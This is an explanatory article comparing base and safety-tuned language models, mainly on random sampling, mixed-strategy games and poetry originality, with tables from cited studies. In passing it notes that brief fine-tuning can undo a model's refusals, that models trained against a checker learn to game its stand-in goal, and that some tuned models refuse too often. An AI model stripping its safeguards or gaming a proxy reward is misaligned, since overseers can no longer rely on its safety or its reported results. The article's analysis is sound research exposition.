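# When to use safety-tuned language models and when to use base models

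## Base models, tuned models and what safety tuning adds

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the network to an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the further training that teaches the network to follow instructions, give answers people like and refuse harmful requests. Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to reduce harmful output. A model that has gone through the full standard post-training is called a tuned model, and nearly all chat assistants in public use are tuned models.

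Tuning helps on most tasks, but it also tends to narrow the range of what a model produces. Some work depends on that range, such as simulating the answers of a thousand survey respondents, drafting many different openings for a story, or playing a game against someone who is looking for a pattern. For such work, a user might prefer a base model or one of several kinds between base and fully tuned. The choice affects the quality of the output and the chance that it does harm.

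### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Pretraining adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

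Temperature is a setting that acts on the draw and leaves the network alone. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the program samples from the distribution as the network computed it. Take the text "She opened the door and saw a", and suppose that only four tokens can follow:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
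|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| letter | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable token, and as T approaches zero the program picks "man" every time. A high temperature flattens the distribution but doesn't change the order, so "piano" is the least probable token at every setting. Flattening makes unlikely tokens more probable whether they are surprising or senseless, and most of the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary would make nonsense after "saw a". Users can exclude the least likely tokens by drawing only from the k most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p).

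### What each stage of post-training trains for

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Trainers collect instructions with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each answer token, given the tokens before it. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it ignores the instruction tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) calls the product of this stage "form", meaning that the model now answers where its base model would have continued the text. SFT datasets have grown from roughly 10,000 examples in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe, to 939,344 prompts in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024).

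Preference optimisation works on whole answers. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trainers fit a reward model r to those judgements, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones, and then adjust the language model π to maximise the expected value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer the model has generated. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model it started from, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains on the pairs of answers directly, without a separate reward model. Lambert says this stage mainly improves style, meaning tone, warmth and layout, with a smaller gain in ability.

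RLHF may involve human feedback only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, runs reinforcement learning against a published reward model and collects no new human labels. Its trainers use this stage to improve the quality of open-ended answers, which no program can check.

When a program can check the model's answers, trainers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a maths problem or writes code, a checker tests the result, and the update makes successful attempts more probable. Because the model learns from its own graded attempts, it is no longer limited by a demonstrator's skill. Verma warns that, although flattery doesn't work on a checker, a model trained with one that tests a stand-in for the goal will become good at the stand-in.

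Current practice is more complicated than this sequence. Leading models go through many rounds of training. For several open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers train multiple specialist models and then distil them into one.

Tülu 3 mixes safety prompts into its other training data instead of having a separate safety-tuning stage. There are 110,983 safety prompts in the SFT data, or about 12%, and they make up about 15% of the pool for preference optimisation. Some of these prompts have little to do with harm and teach the model to decline requests that are incomplete or unanswerable, or that treat it as a person. The reinforcement learning stage covers only mathematics and instructions that a program can check.

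### Three aims under the word "alignment"

Many papers call any post-trained model "aligned", so the word covers three different aims: following instructions, pleasing whoever rates the answers, and avoiding harm. A model that writes exactly three paragraphs on request has followed an instruction, even if the paragraphs are dull or harmful. A model that opens with sympathy and puts its advice in bullet points may please a rater without being any safer.

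Lambert and colleagues published scores for their 8-billion-parameter model after each stage, and three of their measures correspond roughly to the three aims. IFEval tests whether an answer meets explicit constraints, AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate of chat answers, and the safety score averages six tests.

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
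| Pleasing raters (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Avoiding harm (safety average) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Preference optimisation nearly tripled the chat score but lowered the safety score by about six points, even though its training data included safety prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model's scores changed in the same directions. Pleasing raters and avoiding harm are therefore separate goals, and a training run can make a model better at one and worse at the other.

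The same team also ran SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety data. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The other eleven scores dropped by about half a point on average, and some rose slightly, so the team called safety "orthogonal" to the other skills. This is good evidence that a developer can leave out most safety data and still get a competent assistant. It doesn't show how safety data affects variety, because none of the twelve benchmarks measures how much a model's answers differ from one another.

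The effect of safety tuning is easiest to see in refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two tuned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT. Each model began about 96% of its responses with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

### The range of models on offer

Between "base" and "tuned" lie several kinds of model that people often run together.

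| Model | Training | Ordinary request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining only | Continues the text, which may or may not yield an answer | Often continues it |
| Lightly tuned | Instruction training with little or no safety tuning | Answers | Often complies |
| Helpful-only | The developer's own post-training, minus the training to refuse | Answers | Complies |
| Tuned | Full standard post-training | Answers | Usually refuses |
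| Refusal-removed | Full post-training, after which someone else takes the refusals out | Answers | Usually complies |

The Tülu 3 model trained without safety data is lightly tuned, and its score of 74.7 shows that such a model is not necessarily unsafe. The reason may be that many of the remaining training answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which refuse some requests themselves. Two other instruction-tuned models of the same size that Lambert and colleagues tested scored 43.5 and 47.8, so scores vary widely among lightly tuned models.

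A tuned model with its refusals removed differs from a base model, though the two are easy to confuse because both may comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues report that brief further training can undo a model's refusals. But the rest of post-training is what makes the model follow instructions and write in a style that raters like, and removing refusals is not meant to undo that. There is therefore no reason to expect such a model to have the broad output distribution of a base model.

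"Unaligned" is just as loose a term. Qi and colleagues use it for pretrained models. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares "aligned" and "unaligned" versions of four models on XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals, and the difference depends heavily on the model. In English, the aligned version of Gemma 3 27B refused 15% of prompts and the unaligned version refused 1%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7% and 8%.

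### How to put a request to a base model

A base model prompted with "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The model has learned the answer, but to get it, the user has to supply text that the answer would naturally continue, such as "The capital of France is".

In a fuller example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on that base, stopped after giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

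For a creative request the difference in phrasing is larger. A tuned model needs only an instruction:

> Suggest a name for a small bakery in a harbour town.

For a base model the user writes the beginning of a page on which such names would appear:

> Readers' favourite bakery names from the coast
>
> 1. The Salt Loaf
> 2. Harbour Crumb
> 3.

The model fills in the third line and will probably go on to a fourth, so the user's program has to cut the text off at the line break. The two names already on the list also make the next one more likely to resemble them, so a carelessly written document produces poor output even from a capable model.

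Software hides a similar step for tuned models. A chat template wraps the instruction in markers that separate the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn, and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. All of post-training uses this layout, so the model has learned to write an answer after that last marker.

Any comparison of base and tuned models involves two different prompts. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) gave each tuned model its own template and the base model the bare instruction, sometimes reworded to read less like a command. This is fair because each model gets the format that suits it, but part of any measured gap could come from the wording.

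### Five senses of "unpredictable output"

People who want less predictable output from a model may want quite different things.

Some tasks require a set of samples that match a stated distribution. For example, a model asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 should return each number one time in eleven, so a tester has to collect many answers to judge it. A common measure of the error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A model that should call heads half the time but calls it 70% of the time has an error of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

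A player needs moves that the opponent cannot guess. Game theorists call a plan of random moves with set probabilities a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe mixed strategy plays each move a third of the time. Correct frequencies are not enough, because the opponent can also use the order of past moves to predict the next one. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time but loses every round to anyone who spots the cycle.

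A writer who asks for twenty plot suggestions wants output diversity, or variety across answers. There is no target distribution to match, and the answers only have to differ in wording or, more usefully, in meaning. The corresponding failure is mode collapse, where a model returns one or a few answers although many would be acceptable. Output diversity can rise on one task and fall on another. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes sample responses in which a fine-tuned model told more kinds of joke than the chat model it started from, but wrote stories about a girl in a village more often. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is a reason to be wary of a single diversity score.

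We judge a single work's originality by comparing it with what others have already written. Originality is separate from the variety of a model's outputs, because a model could produce the same original poem every time or a hundred different poems that are all trite.

A researcher who uses a model to simulate a population wants the model's answers to match the population's actual spread of opinion. If 60% of people favour a measure, 30% oppose it and 10% have no view, the answers should divide in those proportions. More randomness can make the match worse, since an even three-way split would also be wrong.

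### The question in its 2025 form

West and Potts framed the current debate by proposing that alignment techniques, though useful, "should not be universally applied". They started from a complaint by the editors of a book of AI poetry that newer, more aligned models wrote worse poems. They tested models on generating random numbers, playing two strategy games and writing short poems, which involve matching a distribution, evading an opponent and being original, respectively. They did not study simulated opinion.

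The paper's "aligned" models are three versions of Tülu (after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe) and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, all built from the Llama 3.1 base. Even a model that has had only SFT counts as aligned. The comparison therefore tests post-training as a whole, which combines instruction-following, pleasing raters and avoiding harm. None of the models isolates the effect of the safety data, so the paper's design doesn't support a case against safety tuning in particular.

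They claim that current techniques may wear away useful abilities that the base model had, but they do not recommend giving base models to everyone. Their ethics statement says that they "only advocate for the deployment of safe systems to the general public", and that their work should not lead to the deployment of large, untested base models. One can accept their claim and still want safeguards on every deployed system, as long as some safeguards can sit outside the model's weights.

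## Random numbers and games of strategy

Picking a random number is the simplest task that needs unpredictable output. West and Potts asked each of their Llama 3.1 models, at 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, for a random integer from 0 to 10, and repeated the request until they had 1,500 usable answers. The tuned models returned 7 far too often, and Llama 3.1 Instruct, the worst of them, returned it most of the time. People also favor 7 when they try to name a random number. The base models came much closer to an even spread, but 7 was still their most common answer, so the bias probably starts in pretraining and gets worse with tuning.

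West and Potts measured the unevenness with Pearson's chi-square statistic. For each of the eleven numbers, it squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count, then adds up these values. The tuned models scored roughly ten times as high as their base model, or more. Every 70B model, including the base, was further from uniform than its 8B counterpart.

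West and Potts tested whether base models do better simply because their probabilities are flatter, in which case a tuned model at a higher temperature would do just as well. They raised the temperature of each tuned 8B model until its next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base model's, but the numbers it returned were still less even. Some of the added randomness had gone to tokens that were not valid answers.

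### Ten numbers at once

A model that writes ten numbers in one answer can take the earlier ones into account. In this version of the test all the models' counts became more even:

| Model | Chi-square, 8B | Chi-square, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 |

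A fair source with eleven outcomes averages about 10 on this statistic. At 70B, the numbers from all three Tülu versions look more uniform than those from the base model.

But a model can choose each number about equally often without being random, by never repeating itself. In ten fair draws from eleven numbers, about three on average will repeat an earlier draw, and only about one sequence in 650 has no repeats. West and Potts found that three repeats was the most common result for a real random source and for the base models, while zero was the most common for every tuned model. Someone who has seen nine different numbers from such a model can narrow the tenth down to two candidates. The chi-square table counts only frequencies, so it makes the tuned models look more random than they are.

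### Playing against an opponent who knows the odds

In a game, an opponent can exploit predictable moves. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program. Before each round, the program read the model's next-token distribution, added up the probability of all the tokens that could begin "rock", "paper" or "scissors", and played the move that beats the most likely one. The model's own move was still drawn at random, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, so the program could not determine it in advance.

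The cost is easy to work out. Suppose the model's likeliest move is rock, with probability p, and the other two moves share the remainder equally. The program plays paper. The model then loses whenever it draws rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors, so its average result per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, is

(1 − p)/2 − p = (1 − 3p)/2

At p = 1/3, the model's average loss per round is 0, so access to the odds gives the program no advantage. The average loss rises to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.85 at p = 0.9, and a model that always plays the same move loses every round.

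In the paper's version of hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place each round and the program searches the most likely one. The published score for perfect play implies seven hiding places. A player who picks each with equal probability escapes six times out of seven, for a net score (wins minus losses) of 71.4 points per hundred rounds. The table gives all results as percentages of rounds.

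| Model | RPS wins | RPS ties | RPS losses | RPS net | Hide-and-seek losses | Hide-and-seek net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 71.4 |
| **8B** | | | | | | |
| Base | 26.3 | 25.9 | 47.9 | −21.6 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 26.0 | 22.5 | 51.4 | −25.4 | 59.1 | −18.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 23.2 | 18.7 | 58.1 | −34.9 | 75.0 | −50.0 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 21.3 | 17.3 | 61.4 | −40.1 | 77.6 | −55.2 |
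| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 20.9 | 21.3 | 57.8 | −36.9 | 56.5 | −13.0 |
| **70B** | | | | | | |
| Base | 34.4 | 16.2 | 49.4 | −15.0 | 24.5 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | 26.4 | 25.9 | 47.7 | −21.3 | 46.9 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | 21.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | −34.0 | 65.1 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 22.3 | 21.8 | 55.9 | −33.6 | 66.8 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 17.0 | 15.9 | 67.1 | −50.1 | 69.0 | −38.0 |

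The base model has the best net score in both games at both sizes, though it is still far from perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a model's loss rate is roughly its average p, because the program always counters the model's most likely move. By that measure, the 70B SFT model (47.7%) was no more predictable than the 70B base model (49.4%). The base model had the better net score because, of its other two moves, the one that beat the program was about twice as common as the one that tied. A cleverer opponent would exploit that imbalance. If every round had the base model's average odds, the program could hold it to −18 by countering its second most likely move instead.

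The base model's lead is large in hide-and-seek, where no ties complicate the comparison. The program found the 70B base model in about a quarter of rounds, the 70B SFT model in nearly half, and the other tuned 70B models in about two thirds.

In West and Potts's rock-paper-scissors games, the base models' most likely move usually had a probability near 0.5. In some rounds, the tuned models' most likely move had a much higher probability than the base models ever reached, and the 70B Llama 3.1 Instruct was sometimes almost certain to play a particular move. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

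The scores show what a very well-informed opponent could gain. An ordinary player would gain less, because few real opponents can read a model's probabilities and ten rounds are not many to learn from. But Foster (2026) points out in *Do Language Models Mix?* that experience against one copy of a model could help an opponent beat other copies, if they run under similar prompts and settings. A company that uses the same model in thousands of negotiations therefore gives opponents many chances to study it.

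### Unequal odds

Many mixed strategies need unequal odds. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee stated the odds in the prompt and asked for one answer per call. They ran most of their tests on GPT-4o, an older tuned model, with 200 calls for each target distribution at temperature 1.

When the prompt called for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. With the odds swapped, it answered B all 200 times. The stated odds determined which answer it gave but had almost no effect on how often it gave that answer. When the prompt asked for an even split between 1 and 5 and ruled out 2, 3 and 4, it obeyed the exclusion but returned the same number in every call. Asked for a uniform integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt forbade 42, it returned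 37 in 52%.

The same team then compared base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the total variation distance from the target, so 0 is a perfect match. The mean also includes a fifth target, a fair coin.

| Target | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 tuned | Mistral v0.3 base | Mistral v0.3 tuned | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
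| Uniform, 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Two options, 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Five options, two peaks | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Five options, skewed | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mean of five targets | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On average, the tuned model is worse than its base in every family, although the tuned Llama model matched the 70/30 target almost exactly and its base did not. The base models are not reliable samplers either. Jang and colleagues counted anything above 0.20 as a failure, and by that standard every base model failed both of the uneven five-option targets.

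Here too the two kinds of model got different prompts. The base models were given three worked examples before the question, while the tuned ones got only an instruction in chat format. Jang and colleagues partly dealt with this in a separate experiment on how the error grows as tuning proceeds, where they gave the tuned Qwen2.5 the same prompt as its base. Its mean distance was still 0.46, against 0.20 for the base, so the difference in prompts explains some of the gap in that family but not most of it.

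Gu, De and colleagues found a similar difference in token probabilities in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper. They asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and measured the probability of each possible first token. With its reasoning switched off, OLMo 3 7B Think, a tuned reasoning model, put 69% on the digit 3. Its base model put between 6% and 14% on each digit. The total variation distance from uniform was 0.65 for the tuned model and 0.11 for the base model.

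Newer models have improved unevenly. When Jang and colleagues repeated the 1-to-100 request on GPT-5.4, it used 59 different numbers and returned the most common one, 73, in only 11% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 all 200 times. Across five newer tuned models and five targets, plain sampling still failed in 21 of 25 cases. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, and 10 of the models failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate request. That standard is harsh, because with enough samples a statistical test will reject even a small bias. The distances that Jang and colleagues report are a better guide to how bad the errors are. On *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a set of 448 sampling problems, several models with strong overall scores got 0% on the shuffling tasks, so skill at one kind of randomness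 may not carry over to another.

### Models can describe what they cannot sample

Tuned models do badly at these tasks even though they can write down the right odds. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o. Eight asked for a single answer per call, either plainly or with help such as worked examples, a warning about the bias or step-by-step instructions. Answers to the plain request were 0.52 from the target on average, and the best of the other seven prompts reduced this only to 0.43. The remaining two prompts asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, either as a table of probabilities or as a list of 20 example draws, and both results were within 0.03 of the target.

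One of the failed prompts told GPT-4o to use a standard sampling method, which is to pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and then look up which option's range contains u. For a 70/30 target, any u below 0.7 gives A and any u above it gives B. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but the values of u that it wrote all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. The method converts a random number into a choice, and the model had no random number to start from. GPT-4o did worse still on the skewed five-option target, where its answer matched the option that its u selected only 20% of the time.

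The lists of 20 examples had nearly the right proportions, but GPT-4o wrote the items in almost the same order in every call, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. An opponent who had seen one list could predict the next, so these lists are a poor substitute for random draws.

Base models can also describe the odds. On all five targets of the three-family comparison, lists from the Llama 3.1 8B base model came within 0.17 of the target, and lists from its tuned version came within 0.10. So knowledge of the odds is present before tuning and remains afterward, and the natural remedy is to have the model give the probabilities and use ordinary software to make the draw.

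### Why a higher temperature does not repair the draw

Jang and colleagues explain GPT-4o's behaviour by the scores it gives to candidate answers. If the top two tokens' scores differ by Δ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the first is exp(Δ/T) times as likely as the second at temperature T. For several targets, GPT-4o's top two scores differed by around 14 nats or more.

At T = 1, a gap of 14 nats makes the top answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the runner-up. At T = 2, the highest setting that the interface allows, the ratio is still about 1,100 to 1. To get a 70/30 split the ratio has to come down to 7/3, which means

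T = 14 / ln(7/3) ≈ 16.5

Even if the interface allowed such a setting, it would ruin the output, because temperature acts on every token in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 other tokens score 30 nats below the top answer. At T = 1 they practically never appear. At T = 16.5 each is about 16% as likely as the top answer, so the model would produce one of the two permitted answers in fewer than one draw in ten thousand.

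No single temperature would suit every target. A three-way split of 50, 30 and 20% had a gap of only 3.75 nats and would need a temperature of about 7, while a skewed five-way target had a gap above 16 nats and would need about 56. No finite temperature can produce an exactly even split between two answers unless their scores are already equal. When Jang and colleagues added the 70/30 instruction to a prompt, the gap between A and B grew from 6.5 to 14.75 nats, so asking for a mixture made GPT-4o put even more of its probability on one answer.

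Gu and colleagues ran Qwen3 models at temperatures as high as 10. The numbers still failed the statistical tests, and the models increasingly failed to put an answer in the required place.

### Letting the program make the draw

If the options and their odds are known in advance, there is no need to switch to a base model, because any programming language has a function for producing random numbers. West and Potts say that their number test has limited direct significance for this reason.

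Foster's experiment with 2026 models supports this. He asked six tuned models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters at stated odds from 1% to 99%. All six wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without help, their average error was between 15 and 19 percentage points, because they nearly always gave the more likely letter. Letting them see their earlier choices produced a different fault. At 50/50, Gemma 4 gave exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-choice runs, while fair coin tosses would do so in about 12. This is another form of the tuned Llama models' tendency to avoid repeats.

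Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a fresh random number between 0 and 1. They used it almost every time, and the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about the error that perfect sampling would produce by chance. With two options, this error equals total variation distance, which was 0.03 to 0.15, or 3 to 15 points, for the three base models in Jang and colleagues' comparison, where the target was 70/30. The models and targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a tuned model with a random-number tool looks at least as good as a base model here and probably better.

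The tool may not work properly. Software generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same results. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw their numbers. The models wrote reasonable code without setting a seed, but the results were nearly identical across runs, possibly because the environment running the code reset itself to the same seed each time. The team then told the models to seed the generator from the clock. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left that line out, and requests made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest a generator that keeps its state between calls, so that models don't need to set a seed.

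Sometimes the person building a system can have ordinary code make a random choice instead of the model. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to play a security guard who inspects one of four servers, and told them to pick each server equally often. An attacker who strikes the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the third server in 70% of calls and almost never inspected the first or the last, the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time. One line of code could choose the server instead. The Gemini models also tended to make C the right answer when they wrote multiple-choice questions, and Zhao and colleagues likewise found that right answers were spread unevenly across positions. A program can shuffle the options after the model has written them.

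### When the model has to decide whether to randomise

A random-number tool is less help if the model also has to work out that it should use one. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies, a game in which Row wins more by matching the other player and Column wins more by not matching. The prizes, with Row's first, are as follows:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
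| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player mixes actions so that the other gains nothing by favouring one. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects qk + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. The two are equal when q = 1/k. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so by the same reasoning Row should play Top half the time, however large k is. This is counterintuitive because a bigger prize for Top seems like a reason to play it more, but an opponent who expects Row to do so will play Right.

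Without the tool, all six models mistakenly favored the action with the bigger prize. With k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies as Row. Human players in a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt chose it 96% of the time. Foster read a sample of the written reasoning, and every reply he sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 calculated the correct mix, then gave a reason for choosing one action, so ignorance of game theory does not fully explain the result. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had already reported the same gap between working out a strategy and carrying it out.

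Next, Foster offered the random-number tool, telling the models that they could use it if they found it useful:

| Model | Use of the tool when k was 4 or 8 | Average error (percentage points) | Could an opponent profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly always | 2.2 | No clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 | No clear gain |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 8.5 | Yes |
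| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (k = 8 only) | 12.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 19.1 | Yes |

To see whether an opponent could profit, Foster chose the best reply to one half of a model's answers and tried it against the other half. For the four models marked "yes", the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Gemini and Gemma 4 used the tool almost every time at k = 2, where neither action looks better, and mostly stopped using it when the prize for Top went up. Nemotron, by contrast, used the tool in nearly every game but still played far from the equilibrium mix as Column, since a random-number generator can't correct the wrong odds.

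These results are a little unfair to the models, because Foster never told them to randomise or to expect a clever opponent, and the game was a single round against a stranger. If the stranger picks Left and Right equally often, then at k = 8 Top's average payoff is three times Bottom's, so choosing Top can be a sensible bet. It becomes a mistake once opponents learn to expect it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the decision to randomise from the production of random numbers, and found that stronger models randomised more when told in the prompt that uniform play was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents they stopped randomising and exploited the opponent's patterns, as a good player would.

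West and Potts say that agents acting for people will need mixed strategies, and the case they have in mind is bargaining. An agent buying a used car, for example, has to decide whether to accept the latest price or hold out. If it always accepts at the same point, a dealer who has met other copies of the agent will learn where that point is. Randomizing would protect the buyer, but before a random number generator can help, the agent has to notice that it should be unpredictable, settle on the options and work out reasonable odds. After the draw, it has to write a message that does not give the result away. If it writes "this is my final offer" only when it is about to walk out, the dealer can predict its next move from the wording.

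A base model wouldn't necessarily do this any better. Its phrasing might vary more, which could hide some of those signs. But that variation reflects its training text, and nothing makes it match the odds that a bargaining position calls for. Even in rock-paper-scissors, where each move should come up a third of the time, the base models' most common move came up about half the time. West and Potts didn't test bargaining and Foster didn't test base models, so it's still a guess that a base model would negotiate better. For now, the better choice is probably a tuned model whose operator identifies the choices that matter, sets the odds and has a program make the draw.

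## Originality and variety in writing and problem solving

A random-number tool can choose from a list of options, but a writer who turns to a language model usually has no list and wants the model to come up with the options. Those options have to be good as well as original and varied, since a model that strung words together at random would produce plenty of variety but nothing people wanted to read.

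### Twelve poetry contests

West and Potts tested originality with four-line poems on four everyday topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). They compared three of their 70B models: the Llama 3.1 base, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the full Tülu recipe. They took five random poems per topic from each model. Paid raters saw the poems in pairs and said which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. Each question was a separate task, so that one judgement would not influence another. The four topics and three questions made 12 contests, each with 15 poems and 60 paired judgements, for 720 judgements in all.

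West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to turn the judgements into a ranking. The model gives each poem a strength s and assumes that poem i beats poem j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). They fitted the strengths to best explain the judgements, and the poem with the highest strength wins the contest.

| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
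| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, but never the most pleasant one. It won one preference contest, but its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. West and Potts infer that raters' opinions of base poems vary widely. The poems may instead be uneven in quality, with one good poem among several poor ones.

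Among the published poems on sleep, for example, all five by Llama 3.1 Instruct begin with "Softly". The base model's five include a small prayer, a lullaby and the winner for originality, which opens "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power". That line probably stood out from the other entries, two thirds of which came from tuned models, though a reader of Victorian verse would find nothing new in it. The contests therefore measured originality relative to 14 other machine-written poems, which is partly a matter of variety.

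If all three models were equally likely to win each contest, the base model would win all four originality contests only one time in 81, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result rests on only 20 base poems from one model family, and each poem appeared in eight judgements on average, so the exact order within a contest is unreliable. Winning a contest also depends on the best of a model's five poems, so a win is little evidence about its typical poem. The result is therefore more relevant to a poet who reads several drafts and keeps one than to most people who ask an assistant for a poem, because they read the first one it writes.

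### Why preference data favour pleasant writing

West and Potts also measured how well the three rankings agreed, using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation with preference averaged 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality. With four contests of 15 poems, chance alone would typically move such an average by about 0.13, so these raters seem to have been indifferent to originality rather than put off by it.

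If raters prefer pleasant writing, preference optimisation will favour it, because it trains the model towards the answers that raters chose. The objective does not reward originality. Pooling many people's judgements adds to the effect. Suppose 40% of raters love a strange poem and 60% prefer a conventional one. The conventional poem wins most comparisons. A reward model gives each poem a single score, so the trained model learns to write the conventional poem for everybody.

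Reward models may also give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores agreed less with the average human rating among answers that people rated about equally, and among answers on which people disagreed. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer.

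### The style that tuning adds

A larger study of prose, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026), compared base and tuned versions of the same models. Both versions continued the same first lines from human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and the researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

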